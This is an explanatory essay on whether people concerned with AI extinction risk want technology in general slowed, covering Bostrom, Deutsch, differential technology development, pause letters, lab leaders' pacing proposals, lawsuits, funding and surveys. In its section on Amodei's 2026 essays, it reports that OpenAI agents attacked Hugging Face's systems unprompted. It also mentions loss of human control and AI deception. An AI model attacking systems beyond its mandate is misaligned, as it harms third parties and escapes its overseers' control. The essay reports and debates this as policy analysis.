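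This leaves policing and governance. To show what sufficient policing might involve, Bostrom imagined a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device around their neck with cameras and microphones. Software scans the recordings for suspicious behavior and alerts officers, who can send the police or a drone. He estimated that it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP, at $140 per person a year. It would do little about states that want to attack each other, so stopping them would require a strong enough global authority.

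Critics often read Bostrom's argument as a call for mass surveillance. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum essay *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* objected that Bostrom calls surveillance necessary only if someone discovers a sufficiently terrible weapon, such as a way for one person to start a pandemic that kills billions. The objection is mostly right. Bostrom acknowledged that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let go, and he offered no overall verdict. But his argument favors building some capacity for surveillance and world government before anyone knows whether it is needed, because building it would take many years and the warning might come only hours or days ahead. He also listed much less drastic, partial protections for biology, such as background checks on the staff of some laboratories.

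Bostrom thinks surveillance and global governance would make it safe to continue developing technology even if the hypothesis is true. Many people in the progress movement would not accept these measures in exchange for that safety. In Collier and Crawford's exchange, Crawford objected to AI proposals that would need "a frightening expansion of government surveillance". Someone who agrees with both Bostrom and Crawford has a reason to reconsider restraint, but Bostrom's argument supports it only where people can tell that a technology is unusually dangerous.

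### Deutsch's argument for speed

The physicist David Deutsch also starts from people's ignorance about the future but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argued that nobody can predict what people will discover, because anyone who could would have discovered it already. So nobody can foresee every danger, and precautions protect people only from the dangers they have thought of. To deal with the others, people need the knowledge to find a solution quickly and the wealth to pay for it. Slowing down science and growth would leave them with less of both. Deutsch believes that people can solve any problem with the right knowledge, as long as the laws of physics allow a solution. He thinks past civilizations collapsed because they knew too little.

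The last few decades offer him some support. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who once worked on AI and came to doubt whether he should, recalls in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) that his childhood teachers expected nuclear war, acid rain, the ozone hole or something similar to kill huge numbers of people. He notes that many of those predictions didn't come true, often because people found solutions that very few had anticipated. He calls this "just-in-time safety" and finds it both scary and wildly successful.

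The ozone hole is his most detailed example. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to CFCs. Scientists took decades to understand that CFCs damage the ozone layer. Governments then agreed in the Montreal Protocol to replace them everywhere. Du Pont, the largest manufacturer, supported the change after some hesitation, partly because it had begun looking for substitutes more than ten years earlier and expected to sell them.

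A world with less atmospheric science or chemistry would have solved this problem more slowly, as Deutsch would predict. But chemistry had also caused the problem, and governments solved it by combining new knowledge with a targeted ban. It isn't obvious that either would have been enough alone.

The damage to the ozone layer also built up slowly, while Bostrom's homemade bombs would leave very little time to discover anything. And there may be weapons that no later invention can stop. Nielsen calls these dominant "recipes for ruin", meaning cheap and simple instructions for causing a catastrophe that are extremely hard to defend against. Deutsch's principle could still be true if such weapons exist, since the solution might be never to build them. But people would have to know that in advance, and Deutsch says they can't count on foresight.

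Whether speed helps also depends on what kind of remedy people are waiting for. Suppose that at the current pace of research a dangerous invention will arrive in 20 years, and that people can protect themselves either with a technical defense due in 30 years or with a treaty that will take 25 years to negotiate however fast science moves:

| Pace of all research | Danger arrives | Unprotected years if only the defense works | Unprotected years if only the treaty works |
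|---|---|---|---|
| Half the current pace | Year 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Current pace | Year 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Twice the current pace | Year 10 | 5 | 15 |

Deutsch is right that slowing everything down makes people less safe when they need an invention, but a general slowdown could save them if they need a treaty. Bostrom gives some reason to expect long negotiations, noting that the superpowers lived in fear of nuclear war for decades and achieved only limited disarmament. So a believer in general caution has to argue that politics, rather than research, will usually be the bottleneck, and a believer in speed has to argue the reverse.

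### Differential technology development

Both sides of that argument treat all research as speeding up or slowing down together. If the dangerous invention in the example came five years later and the defense five years earlier, they would arrive at the same time, and the overall pace of research could stay the same.

This is the idea behind differential technology development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002. He wanted to speed up protection against natural dangers as well as against other technologies. He pointed out that the principle could work even if humanity were bound to invent everything eventually, because the order of invention would still matter.

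Steering technology can't work if every invention comes as a complete surprise. Bostrom therefore suggested changing his metaphor of inventions as balls drawn from an urn. The balls might have textures that give some clue to their colors, and elastic bands might connect them, so that pulling one out drags others along. He also replaced the single careful hand with a crowd of prospectors seeking gold, glory and citations. Steering is harder in a crowd, because one laboratory's restraint achieves little if its rivals carry on.

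Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Differential technology development* (2022), turned the principle into a proposal for people who fund and regulate research. They published a version in the journal *Science and Public Policy* two years later as *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). Earlier efforts to make innovation responsible had mostly tried to shape one technology at a time. Sandbrink and colleagues wanted governments to look at how technologies affect each other and change their relative timing. They distinguished safety technologies, which make a risky technology itself less dangerous, from defensive technologies, which protect people from its effects, and from substitutes, which provide similar benefits at lower risk. Examples are easy to find in several fields:

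| Source of risk | Safety technology | Defensive technology | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal power | Equipment that captures carbon at the power station | Sea walls | Solar and wind power |
| Research on dangerous pathogens | Sealed cabinets and better ventilation | Vaccines and germ-killing ultraviolet light | Experiments on harmless relatives of the pathogen |
| Advanced AI | Alignment research | Software that is harder to break into | Narrow systems that do one job |

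The proposal requires that people can foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues concluded that both are sometimes possible. Their main example is low-emission energy. Scientists worked out that burning fossil fuels warms the planet, and governments used subsidies and regulations to bring forward the alternatives. Sandbrink and colleagues thought a similar approach looked particularly promising for synthetic biology and AI.

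Climate change is an unusually easy case, however. The harm is gradual and comes from a gas that anyone can measure, and substitutes for fossil fuels exist. Even so, Bostrom wrote in 2019 that efforts to cut emissions had had little effect worldwide. Experts also disagree about how much harm a tonne of carbon dioxide does. Nielsen notes that the US government's estimate was about $50 under Obama, less than $10 under Trump and over $200 under Biden. He has considered taxing AI systems according to the danger they pose, as governments tax carbon. But he thinks this tax would be much harder to set, because a system that seems harmless may have dangerous abilities nobody has noticed.

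The two conditions may also rarely hold at the same time. David Collingridge, whose 1980 book on the control of technology Bostrom cites, observed that a new technology is easy to change while nobody knows its effects, and that by the time people know them, it has become too entrenched to change easily. The physics behind nuclear chain reactions was at the first stage in the early 1930s. It seemed entirely harmless, so someone trying to delay dangerous research would have had no particular reason to pick it.

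The mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could ever distinguish useful techniques from harmful ones. In a 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes at length, he wrote that the two are so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the ...". He thought safety could come only from many small, correct decisions made day by day.

The claim that people can never tell dangerous technologies from beneficial ones seems too strong. Bostrom gives the example of using lasers to enrich uranium. Better lasers might make nuclear electricity slightly cheaper, but they would also make it easier to build a bomb in a small, hidden plant, so he sees little reason to develop them. He would also avoid work on bioweapons and on any method that let a single person change the Earth's climate, but he would speed up work on monitoring disease outbreaks and detecting secret weapons programs.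 He advised people to think twice about DNA synthesis machines, which have many good uses. People can therefore distinguish dangerous technologies from beneficial ones fairly well in some fields, but hardly at all in others. This is a problem for general caution as well as for its critics, because slowing everything down would also delay outbreak monitoring.

### Crawford's objection and the nanotechnology mistake

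Although Crawford complained that talk of steering technology soon turns into calls for a slowdown, he agreed in Collier and Crawford that "there is not a single dial of progress" and that people should choose which technologies to create. But he asked how anyone could tell in advance which technologies would do more good than harm, and which programs would promote the right ones. He thought the biologist Kevin Esvelt had given some very good answers for synthetic biology, but otherwise he heard many people praising the principle and few working out what it would mean in a specific field. He warned effective altruists that they might end up as neo-Luddites in practice, whatever they believed.

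Collier herself gave Crawford an awkward example from the essay in which Bostrom introduced the idea, which she had just reread and found "kind of wild to read now". Bostrom had thought that people might need to build AGI faster so that it could protect them from self-replicating nanotechnology. Crawford replied that this showed how hard it is to predict the future, especially the details that matter most.

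The mistake is serious. A donor who took that suggestion in 2002 might have spent the next twenty years speeding up the technology that most people in the extinction-risk community now fear most, as a defense against machines that nobody has yet built. Bostrom had both dangers in mind but misjudged which would come first and which would matter more, and differential technology development depends heavily on judgments like that. He erred toward building something, so his mistake doesn't support the idea that people who try to steer technology always end up wanting to stop it. It also shows that speeding up a supposedly protective technology can go wrong.

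One way to guard against forecasting errors is to prefer measures that would be worth having even if the forecast were wrong. Collier and Crawford discussed far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that kills germs in the air. Effective altruists want it mainly as protection against engineered pandemics. Crawford wants it because colds and flu make people miserable and cause them to miss a lot of work. Even if nobody ever releases an engineered virus, the lamps will have prevented a great deal of illness. By contrast, a pause in a whole field of research achieves nothing if the danger was imaginary.

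Collier replied to Crawford that differential technology development began with people who doubted that anyone could slow technology down. Bostrom thought bans couldn't solve the nanotechnology problem and proposed steering instead. She said the approach was "as much or more" about what to build as about holding back. She pointed out that very little of Esvelt's work is regulatory. He is involved in security protocols for DNA synthesis machines, monitoring wastewater for viruses, and germicidal light. She saw similar work around her in AI safety, where people were designing better tests of dangerous abilities and finding ways to get useful work out of AI systems they didn't fully trust.

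She also argued that Crawford's skepticism about prediction has an implausible implication. In her view, someone who refuses to put any probability on AI risk is claiming that nobody can tell whether the world is heading for superintelligence or for centuries of business as usual. She didn't believe this, because most arguments about AI risk concern existing technology and what it might do within years or decades. She added that people who think those arguments are bad can say so, but they are then disagreeing about the evidence, not about whether foresight is possible.

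Collier named projects, as Crawford had asked, and he thanked her for the work on safety. But he also had reason to say that calls to slow or halt progress were spreading in AI. Collier conceded part of this, saying that once people have raised the alarm about a real danger, it is hard to control how strongly others respond. She could easily imagine her side repeating the mistake she thinks antinuclear campaigners made in the 1970s.

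### Dynamism and the safety that markets don't supply

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, raised a related concern in her 2025 essay *In Search of a Dynamist Vision for Safe Superhuman AI*, which uses the writer Virginia Postrel's distinction between dynamism and stasis. Dynamists want people to be free to experiment, compete and correct each other's mistakes, and accept that nobody can plan the result. People who prefer stasis want somebody to keep the future under control. Toner takes the dangers of AI seriously, but she thinks many popular ideas in AI safety, such as plans to keep the most powerful systems in a few trusted hands, lean toward stasis.

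Her criticism applies to some specific safety measures as well as to general caution. A rule allowing only three companies to train powerful AI wouldn't slow medicine or energy, but within AI it would remove most of the competition and criticism through which people usually discover mistakes. If foresight is as poor as the nanotechnology example suggests, the officials choosing the three companies could easily choose badly. But trial and error works only if people survive the errors, which is a problem for dynamists. The homemade bombs Bostrom imagines would make open experiment very dangerous, so Toner's position is most convincing for mistakes that do limited damage.

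Nielsen looks for a position between those who want to speed up AI and deny the risk, and those who see no hope except in stopping it. He calls it "coceleration", which means developing safety and capabilities together while keeping safety sufficient throughout. He expects markets to supply some of that safety. For example, after three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed in a single year, sales never recovered, and other manufacturers learned to build safer aircraft. Buyers could see that danger and cared about it. They are much less likely to punish a company for harm that is slow or hard to see, or that falls on other people, as with leaded gasoline and asbestos. In such cases, governments and campaigners have to create the pressure for safety.

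Nielsen argues that alignment research, by making AI systems do what their users want, also makes them easier to sell, which brings in money for more powerful systems. Those systems might help somebody discover a recipe for ruin even if they obeyed their users perfectly. So he thinks alignment research alone isn't enough to make AI safe, and may hasten the danger.

If he is right, it isn't always possible to tell a safety technology from a risky one, even when its inventors have good intentions. But his argument doesn't by itself support general caution, because it could equally justify putting more effort into the safety that companies have no reason to provide, which is what he recommends. He says his instinct was once to slow down, but he has become more sympathetic to coceleration. He still considers a radical slowdown a serious option, but thinks surprisingly few people have worked out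 what institutions it would need or whether such a world would stagnate and then fall into ruin anyway.

Nielsen also explains why arguments about foresight are particularly hard to settle for superintelligence. If a human can describe a route to extinction in detail, it doesn't take superhuman intelligence to find it. A convincing warning would probably make people change course, so the disaster would never happen. And anyone who knew of a practical route would be wise not to publish it. People who want to slow down ask for a concrete path to safety, while people who want to speed up ask for a concrete path to doom. He thinks both are right to worry, but neither demand settles the argument.

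### Preparing for damage without predicting its cause

Another response is to make society better at withstanding harm. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call this resilience and describe it as the most neglected defense against AI risks. The essay announced a new research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab.

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but they think the speed at which people and organizations change will limit its effects. This continues an argument from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. They think many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics ignore these limits. If superintelligence will overwhelm every institution, slowing it down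 can look like the main way to keep people safe. Kapoor and colleagues agree that a slower pace can give people valuable time. But they expect capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on making every model safe or keeping dangerous ones out of the wrong hands. They want a broad set of defenses, with alignment as only one part.

Resilience is attractive because it needs less foresight than steering does. A hospital with its own generator can keep working through a power cut, whether the cause is a storm, a hacker or a faulty AI system. This is close to Deutsch's advice to build up knowledge and wealth for unforeseen problems, except that someone must spend the wealth on generators before the power fails. Growth alone doesn't ensure that spending, because a company that cuts spare capacity to save money becomes both richer and more fragile.

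Some foresight is still necessary, since nobody can strengthen everything at once. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) focus on US critical infrastructure in *Load-Bearing*, warning that AI is becoming part of its core functioning faster than anyone can protect against the risks. A plan for one sector is closer to the detailed work Crawford asked for, and it doesn't require guessing which AI model will cause trouble.

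Resilience is less reassuring about extinction, because spare equipment and trained staff help a society recover only when some part of it still works and can repair the rest. A hostile superintelligence, or a pathogen that spread everywhere before anyone noticed it, might leave no such part. Kapoor and his coauthors expect human institutions to hold AI back enough for people to adapt, and they plan to test that view by measuring how well AI can do AI research. Their first results suggested that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research, since expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. If later systems can do such research, society may have less time to adapt than the case for resilience assumes.

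## What people worried about extinction have asked for

Crawford's complaint in 2021 was partly a factual claim about what other people wanted, based on conversations and one proposal of Toby Ord's. Since then, people who fear extinction have signed open letters, founded protest groups and proposed laws, and some of them run AI companies, so there is now much more evidence to check the claim against.

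### Ord's long reflection

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord described the long reflection as the second of three stages. In the first, humanity brings existential risk down to a low level and makes sure it stays there. In the second, people work out what they want to do with the long future they have secured, and in the third they do it. Ord guessed that the second stage might be worth spending centuries on, which may be what alarmed Crawford. But he wrote that life and progress in most areas would carry on during it, and he compared it to the Renaissance. He wanted people to postpone only major irreversible steps, such as committing humanity to one plan for settling other galaxies.

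This restraint applies to irreversible choices, and Ord placed it after humanity has dealt with its present dangers, so it gives nobody a reason to slow down medicine or energy research today. Crawford wrote in *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* that technology seemed to be "on indefinite hold until we somehow become better people". His impression had some basis, because someone would have to decide which technologies are irreversible, and redesigning human beings would probably be on the list. One commenter answered that Crawford credited effective altruists with far too much power, because so many other people work on economic progress for their own reasons.

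### The 2023 pause letter

The best-known demand for restraint is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories couldn't arrange this quickly. The letter gathered 31,810 signatures. Early signatories included Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak (Fortune, 2023), as well as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell (The Decoder, *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio*).

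A signature is fairly weak evidence of what someone wants. Musk signed the letter and started his own AI company, xAI, the same year. The organizers acknowledged in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that some signatories had hedged and that pranksters had added a few false names. They also stressed that the demand covered only the largest training runs, by "a very small pool of actors", and that companies could go on selling the systems they already had. In the letter itself they wrote that they did not mean "a pause on AI development in general", and they wanted researchers to spend the time making existing systems more accurate, transparent and reliable.

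The letter still contains some of what Crawford had complained about. It calls for developers to build powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable, and for shared safety rules that make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This reverses the burden of proof, as he had feared, although only for powerful AI. The signatories also wanted new regulators and government tracking of large concentrations of computing power, and Crawford rejected similar proposals in 2024. Besides extinction, they worried about machines flooding the world with propaganda and taking over fulfilling jobs, which are reasons to restrain many systems that couldn't kill anyone.

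Some people worried about extinction have listed human cloning, inheritable changes to human genes, gain-of-function research and eugenics as precedents for restraint. People have judged these particular activities dangerous or wrong, so the list fits targeted restraint much better than a general suspicion of technology.

### The superintelligence statement and the pause campaigns

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter and much stronger demand. Its signatories want superintelligence prohibited until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep control of it, and until there is "strong public buy-in" for building it. More than 800 people had signed by the launch, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025), and the institute later counted 134,015.

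The prohibition no longer had a six-month limit, and nobody can say when, or whether, scientists will reach a consensus. The second condition is public support, which people could withhold for reasons other than safety. If most people disliked superintelligence because it would take their jobs, the prohibition would continue even after every scientist agreed that the technology was safe.

The supporters don't quite agree on what they asked for. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, quotes Russell calling the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. In the same announcement, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, says that "experts want to ban it". Tegmark's description seems closer for now, since no developer can yet meet the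 requirement, although in principle one could someday.

Many of the signatories want other kinds of AI to arrive quickly. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore said people should "rapidly develop powerful AI tools that help cure diseases", and the institute presented the statement as an alternative to slowing AI development. This approach may be hard to put into practice, since companies build medical and scientific tools on the same general models they hope to turn into superintelligence. A regulator would have to forbid a system before anyone knew for certain what it could do.

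Protest groups ask for more. PauseAI (2024) proposed stopping the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. The 2023 letter used the same threshold but asked for a pause of at least six months. A fixed threshold becomes stricter as the technology improves. In March 2023 it would have stopped a handful of companies from doing something new, but many developers have since passed it, so it would now stop a large part of the industry. By 2026 the group was asking for a pause on advanced general-purpose AI under a binding international treaty. Its organizers wrote in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that they see the pause as a way to buy time, not as their final goal.

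Others want restraint only as a fallback. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty under which countries would pause AI only if their official AI safety institutes found that the risks had become unacceptable. This proposal is near the boundary between a specific measure and targeted restraint, because countries would not have to stop anything until an institute made that finding.

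### What the leaders of AI companies want

Academics, AI skeptics and local opponents of data centers once led the campaign for slower AI development, but founders and chief scientists of AI companies have since taken it up, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

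Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down, in case the world needs them. No company expects to be able to slow down alone without losing ground to less careful rivals. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

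In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei had already proposed that the government treat AI models much as it treats airplanes. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. This is a specific safety measure, but it is also close to the system of official approval before release that Crawford had warned against two years earlier.

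The same essay contains some of the clearest evidence against the charge of general caution about progress, because Amodei argues for loosening the rules on new drugs. He writes that in fields that AI speeds up, such as medicine and energy, he worries more that regulators will slow progress than that they will miss important risks. A new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory process in the United States or Europe. He wants agencies to prepare to accept computer predictions in place of some animal tests, and to let trials recruit fewer patients for comparison groups.

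By September Amodei wanted AI itself to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and that summer a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace, and that governments then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Pachocki had reached a similar view. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that he believed no laboratory understood alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

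Amodei still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to doing human psychology with bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. As in Bostrom's models, delay is valuable only when someone has specific safety work to do in the meantime, so the argument is hard to extend to technology in general.

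In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a small version of these limits. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), it will wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build the next ones, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. If a company develops a new model every six months, waiting 14 days lengthens the cycle by at most 8%, while waiting 60 to 90 days lengthens it by between a third and a half. Anthropic also postponed training its next model from November to January. Amodei said the delay had let the company move staff to security, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems.

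It's reasonable to discount some of this, because a company near the front of a race may gain from a rule that stops everyone from advancing, and outsiders can't easily tell whether its warnings are sincere. The gap between 14 days and 60 also suggests that competition still determines much of the pace. But if the leaders are exaggerating their fears for commercial reasons, their statements are even weaker evidence of a general fear of progress.

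### Two lawsuits that pull in opposite directions

In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on September 4, 2026, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also called on the laboratories to agree on a pacing framework immediately. They wrote that such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Two weeks later, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had coordinated in a very similar way.

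The plaintiffs say the companies broke antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to compete less. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs date most of the coordination to September 12, when Amodei published his essay and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with him. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

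The plaintiffs in the antitrust suit don't object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking the government for regulation. Their lead lawyer said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. The suit is mainly about who may decide to slow down. Amodei had foreseen this problem and asked the government to make safety talks between companies legally possible.

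In November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division because the companies had not stopped developing new models. They asked a San Francisco court to prevent the companies from developing or deploying any more (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The nonprofits rely on a California law against unfair business practices. The practices they call unlawful include letting AI systems improve themselves and developing AGI or superintelligence (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026). Their complaint supports the case by quoting warnings from the companies' own executives.

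An order on those terms would be one of the most sweeping restraints anyone has sought in the United States, though it would apply to only one technology and five developers. Swenson describes the plaintiffs as online safety and consumer advocacy groups, who are not quite the people Crawford was talking about. One of them, Public Citizen, was campaigning on drug and car safety decades before most people had heard of AI risk. This suggests that fear of extinction has spread well beyond the community that first organized around it, and that this community can no longer decide how others use its arguments.

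### Where the money goes

The largest funder of extinction-risk work, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025), also pays for progress. In Collier and Crawford, Collier pointed out that it makes grants for innovation policy and for metascience, the study of how to make research work better. These grants are relevant because a funder could practice general caution by refusing to pay for progress, which would be quieter than a lawsuit and leave fewer documents behind.

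In February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical research on AI safety and expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months. The next month it announced a fund of at least $120 million over three years, or about $40 million a year, to speed up economic growth and scientific progress. The two amounts aren't strictly comparable, because the first leaves out the organization's other work on AI and its long-running biosecurity program. In total it probably spends considerably more on safety than on growth. That is consistent with the ranking of priorities that Benjamin Todd described to Crawford in 2021, but not with the idea that faster science is harmful, because a funder who believed that would give such projects nothing.

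The groups that campaign for a pause have had much less money. PauseAI's organizers wrote in 2026 that their money would run out in October. The British branch runs on about £100,000 a year, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, which also reports that attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months. Large donors may doubt that protests work, so their absence doesn't show that they oppose a pause. There is more money for regulation than for pausing. The Future of Life Institute started a nationwide campaign for AI safety rules in February 2026, with a budget it described as multimillion-dollar.

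### What surveys have found

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran the largest survey of AI researchers on this question. The 2,778 respondents had all published in leading AI conferences and journals. One question was what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate than the current one, including about 5% who chose "much slower", while 27% chose the current rate and 38% a faster one.

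Between 38% and 51% of the same researchers, depending on how Grace and colleagues worded the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. So at least in 2023, a researcher could take the risk of extinction seriously without wanting AI to slow down, let alone other technology. They answered the survey before AI agents could do a day's work without help, so their views may well have changed.

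Specialists in AI safety and governance supported conditional restraint much more strongly. In a survey of 51 experts that *Coordinated Pausing* cites, 93% thought that companies trying to build AGI should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The sample is small, and the result is less dramatic than it sounds because each expert could take "sufficiently dangerous" to mean dangerous enough to justify a pause.

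The public seems more cautious than the researchers. Hardin reports that in a national US poll, which the Future of Life Institute released with its superintelligence statement, 64% of adults thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation and 5% supported the existing, unregulated approach. Tegmark claimed on this basis that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which would count anyone undecided as an opponent. The institute was also campaigning for the answer that most people gave. But an October 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research center at the University of Chicago, found that most US adults think AI is developing too fast.

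People could give that answer because they worry about their jobs, their children's homework or a data center next door, rather than extinction. We also can't tell from it what they think about the pace of progress in medicine or clean energy, which we would need to know to test for general caution.

### How well the charge holds up

Sorting the main demands by what would stop, and what would let it start again, makes the pattern easier to see:

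| Demand | What would stop | What would end the restraint | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's long reflection, 2020 | Major irreversible choices about the far future | Broad agreement, perhaps after centuries | Targeted restraint |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months, used to agree on safety rules | Targeted restraint |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Targeted restraint |
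| PauseAI, 2026 | Development of advanced general-purpose AI | Knowing how to keep such systems safe | Targeted restraint |
| Amodei's testing proposal, June 2026 | Release of models that fail | A model that passes | Specific safety measure |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Does not apply | Preparation for targeted restraint |
| Amodei's slowdown, September 2026 | The fastest improvement in AI, but not training as such | Safety work catching up | Targeted restraint |
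| Nonprofits' lawsuit, November 2026 | New models from five companies | A decision by the court | Targeted restraint |

None of these people asked for technology in general to slow down, so Crawford's charge is wrong as a description of what the extinction-risk community has publicly demanded.

His 2024 warning, which was about consequences, holds up better. He told Collier that effective altruists try to influence policies and institutions but rarely discuss public opinion. Most people outside their circle, he said, don't see enormous value in progress, and many have been drawn to degrowth. Someone who tells such an audience that one technology might kill everybody can't control what the audience concludes. This was the reasoning behind his remark about neo-Luddites, and he urged effective altruists to watch what was happening "in the actual arena of politics".

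Within AI, events have largely gone the way Crawford feared. Demands grew from a six-month pause to a prohibition with no end date, and then to a lawsuit against all new models from the leading companies. Supporters now include Steve Bannon, evangelical leaders and consumer groups. Much of what Crawford listed as overreach in 2024 is now a respectable position, and the head of a leading AI company supports a version of it. Amodei and Pachocki would reply that the danger grew too, and that people should ask for more restraint when AI systems start attacking other companies. We would expect demands to grow if Crawford were right about political momentum, but also if the evidence of danger had become stronger, so we can't tell from the escalation alone who is right.

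In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen listed "existential risk" with sustainability, tech ethics and degrowth as names for a single campaign against technology and life. This is hard to reconcile with what the people who hold these views want. Supporters of degrowth want rich countries to produce less, while Dario Amodei, who worries about existential risk from AI, hopes that AI will greatly accelerate economic growth and cure most major diseases within a decade.

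Andreessen's other, more serious argument is that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is a form of murder. He doesn't need to show that anyone dislikes technology in general, since a pause on AI alone could hold back most other fields. But a supporter of a pause can accept that it would do great harm and still think extinction would be worse.

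Collier answered that effective altruists' worries are "mostly confined to a specific set of new technologies", namely AI and gene synthesis, and that reducing those dangers takes more technology, such as better computer security and protective equipment. She added that people who work on AI safety sometimes ask whether the same principles would have led them to delay the printing press or the Industrial Revolution. This is a good question for anyone who wants restraint, because if the answer is yes, their principles amount to general caution, whichever technology they are applied to.

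Public demands are an imperfect guide to what people think, because campaigners choose goals they might achieve. Someone who privately wanted less technology of every kind would still do better to start with AI, which most of the public already distrusts. But if many people in the community felt that way, some would presumably have opposed faster drug approval, or objected when their largest funder put $120 million into growth. Since 2021, demands have shifted towards much stronger restraint of one technology, AI. Even the progress movement now debates how far that restraint should go. *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, published by the economics writer Noah Smith in Noahpinion, presents an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a think tank that works to speed up innovation, of whether self-improving AI would justify slowing the most advanced systems.

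## Economic models of growth and survival

Economists can't test by experiment how the speed of progress affects a society's survival, so they have built models in which a society grows richer every year and may also destroy itself. The best-known is by Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. In their model, slowing progress in all technologies at once usually makes a society less likely to survive.

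Trammell and Aschenbrenner have revised their model several times. Aschenbrenner posted the first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), while he was a summer research fellow in Oxford. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Trammell and Aschenbrenner argued that speeding up all technologies together would typically lower the chance that humanity ever destroys itself. The December 2025 version concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimizes the risk is "typically positive and may easily be high", which leaves more room than the 2024 version did for the possibility that growth is too fast. Andrew Leigh, an economist in the Australian government, summarized a further draft from January 2026 in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026). On his reading, faster growth can raise or reduce the risk, depending on what it does to protection.

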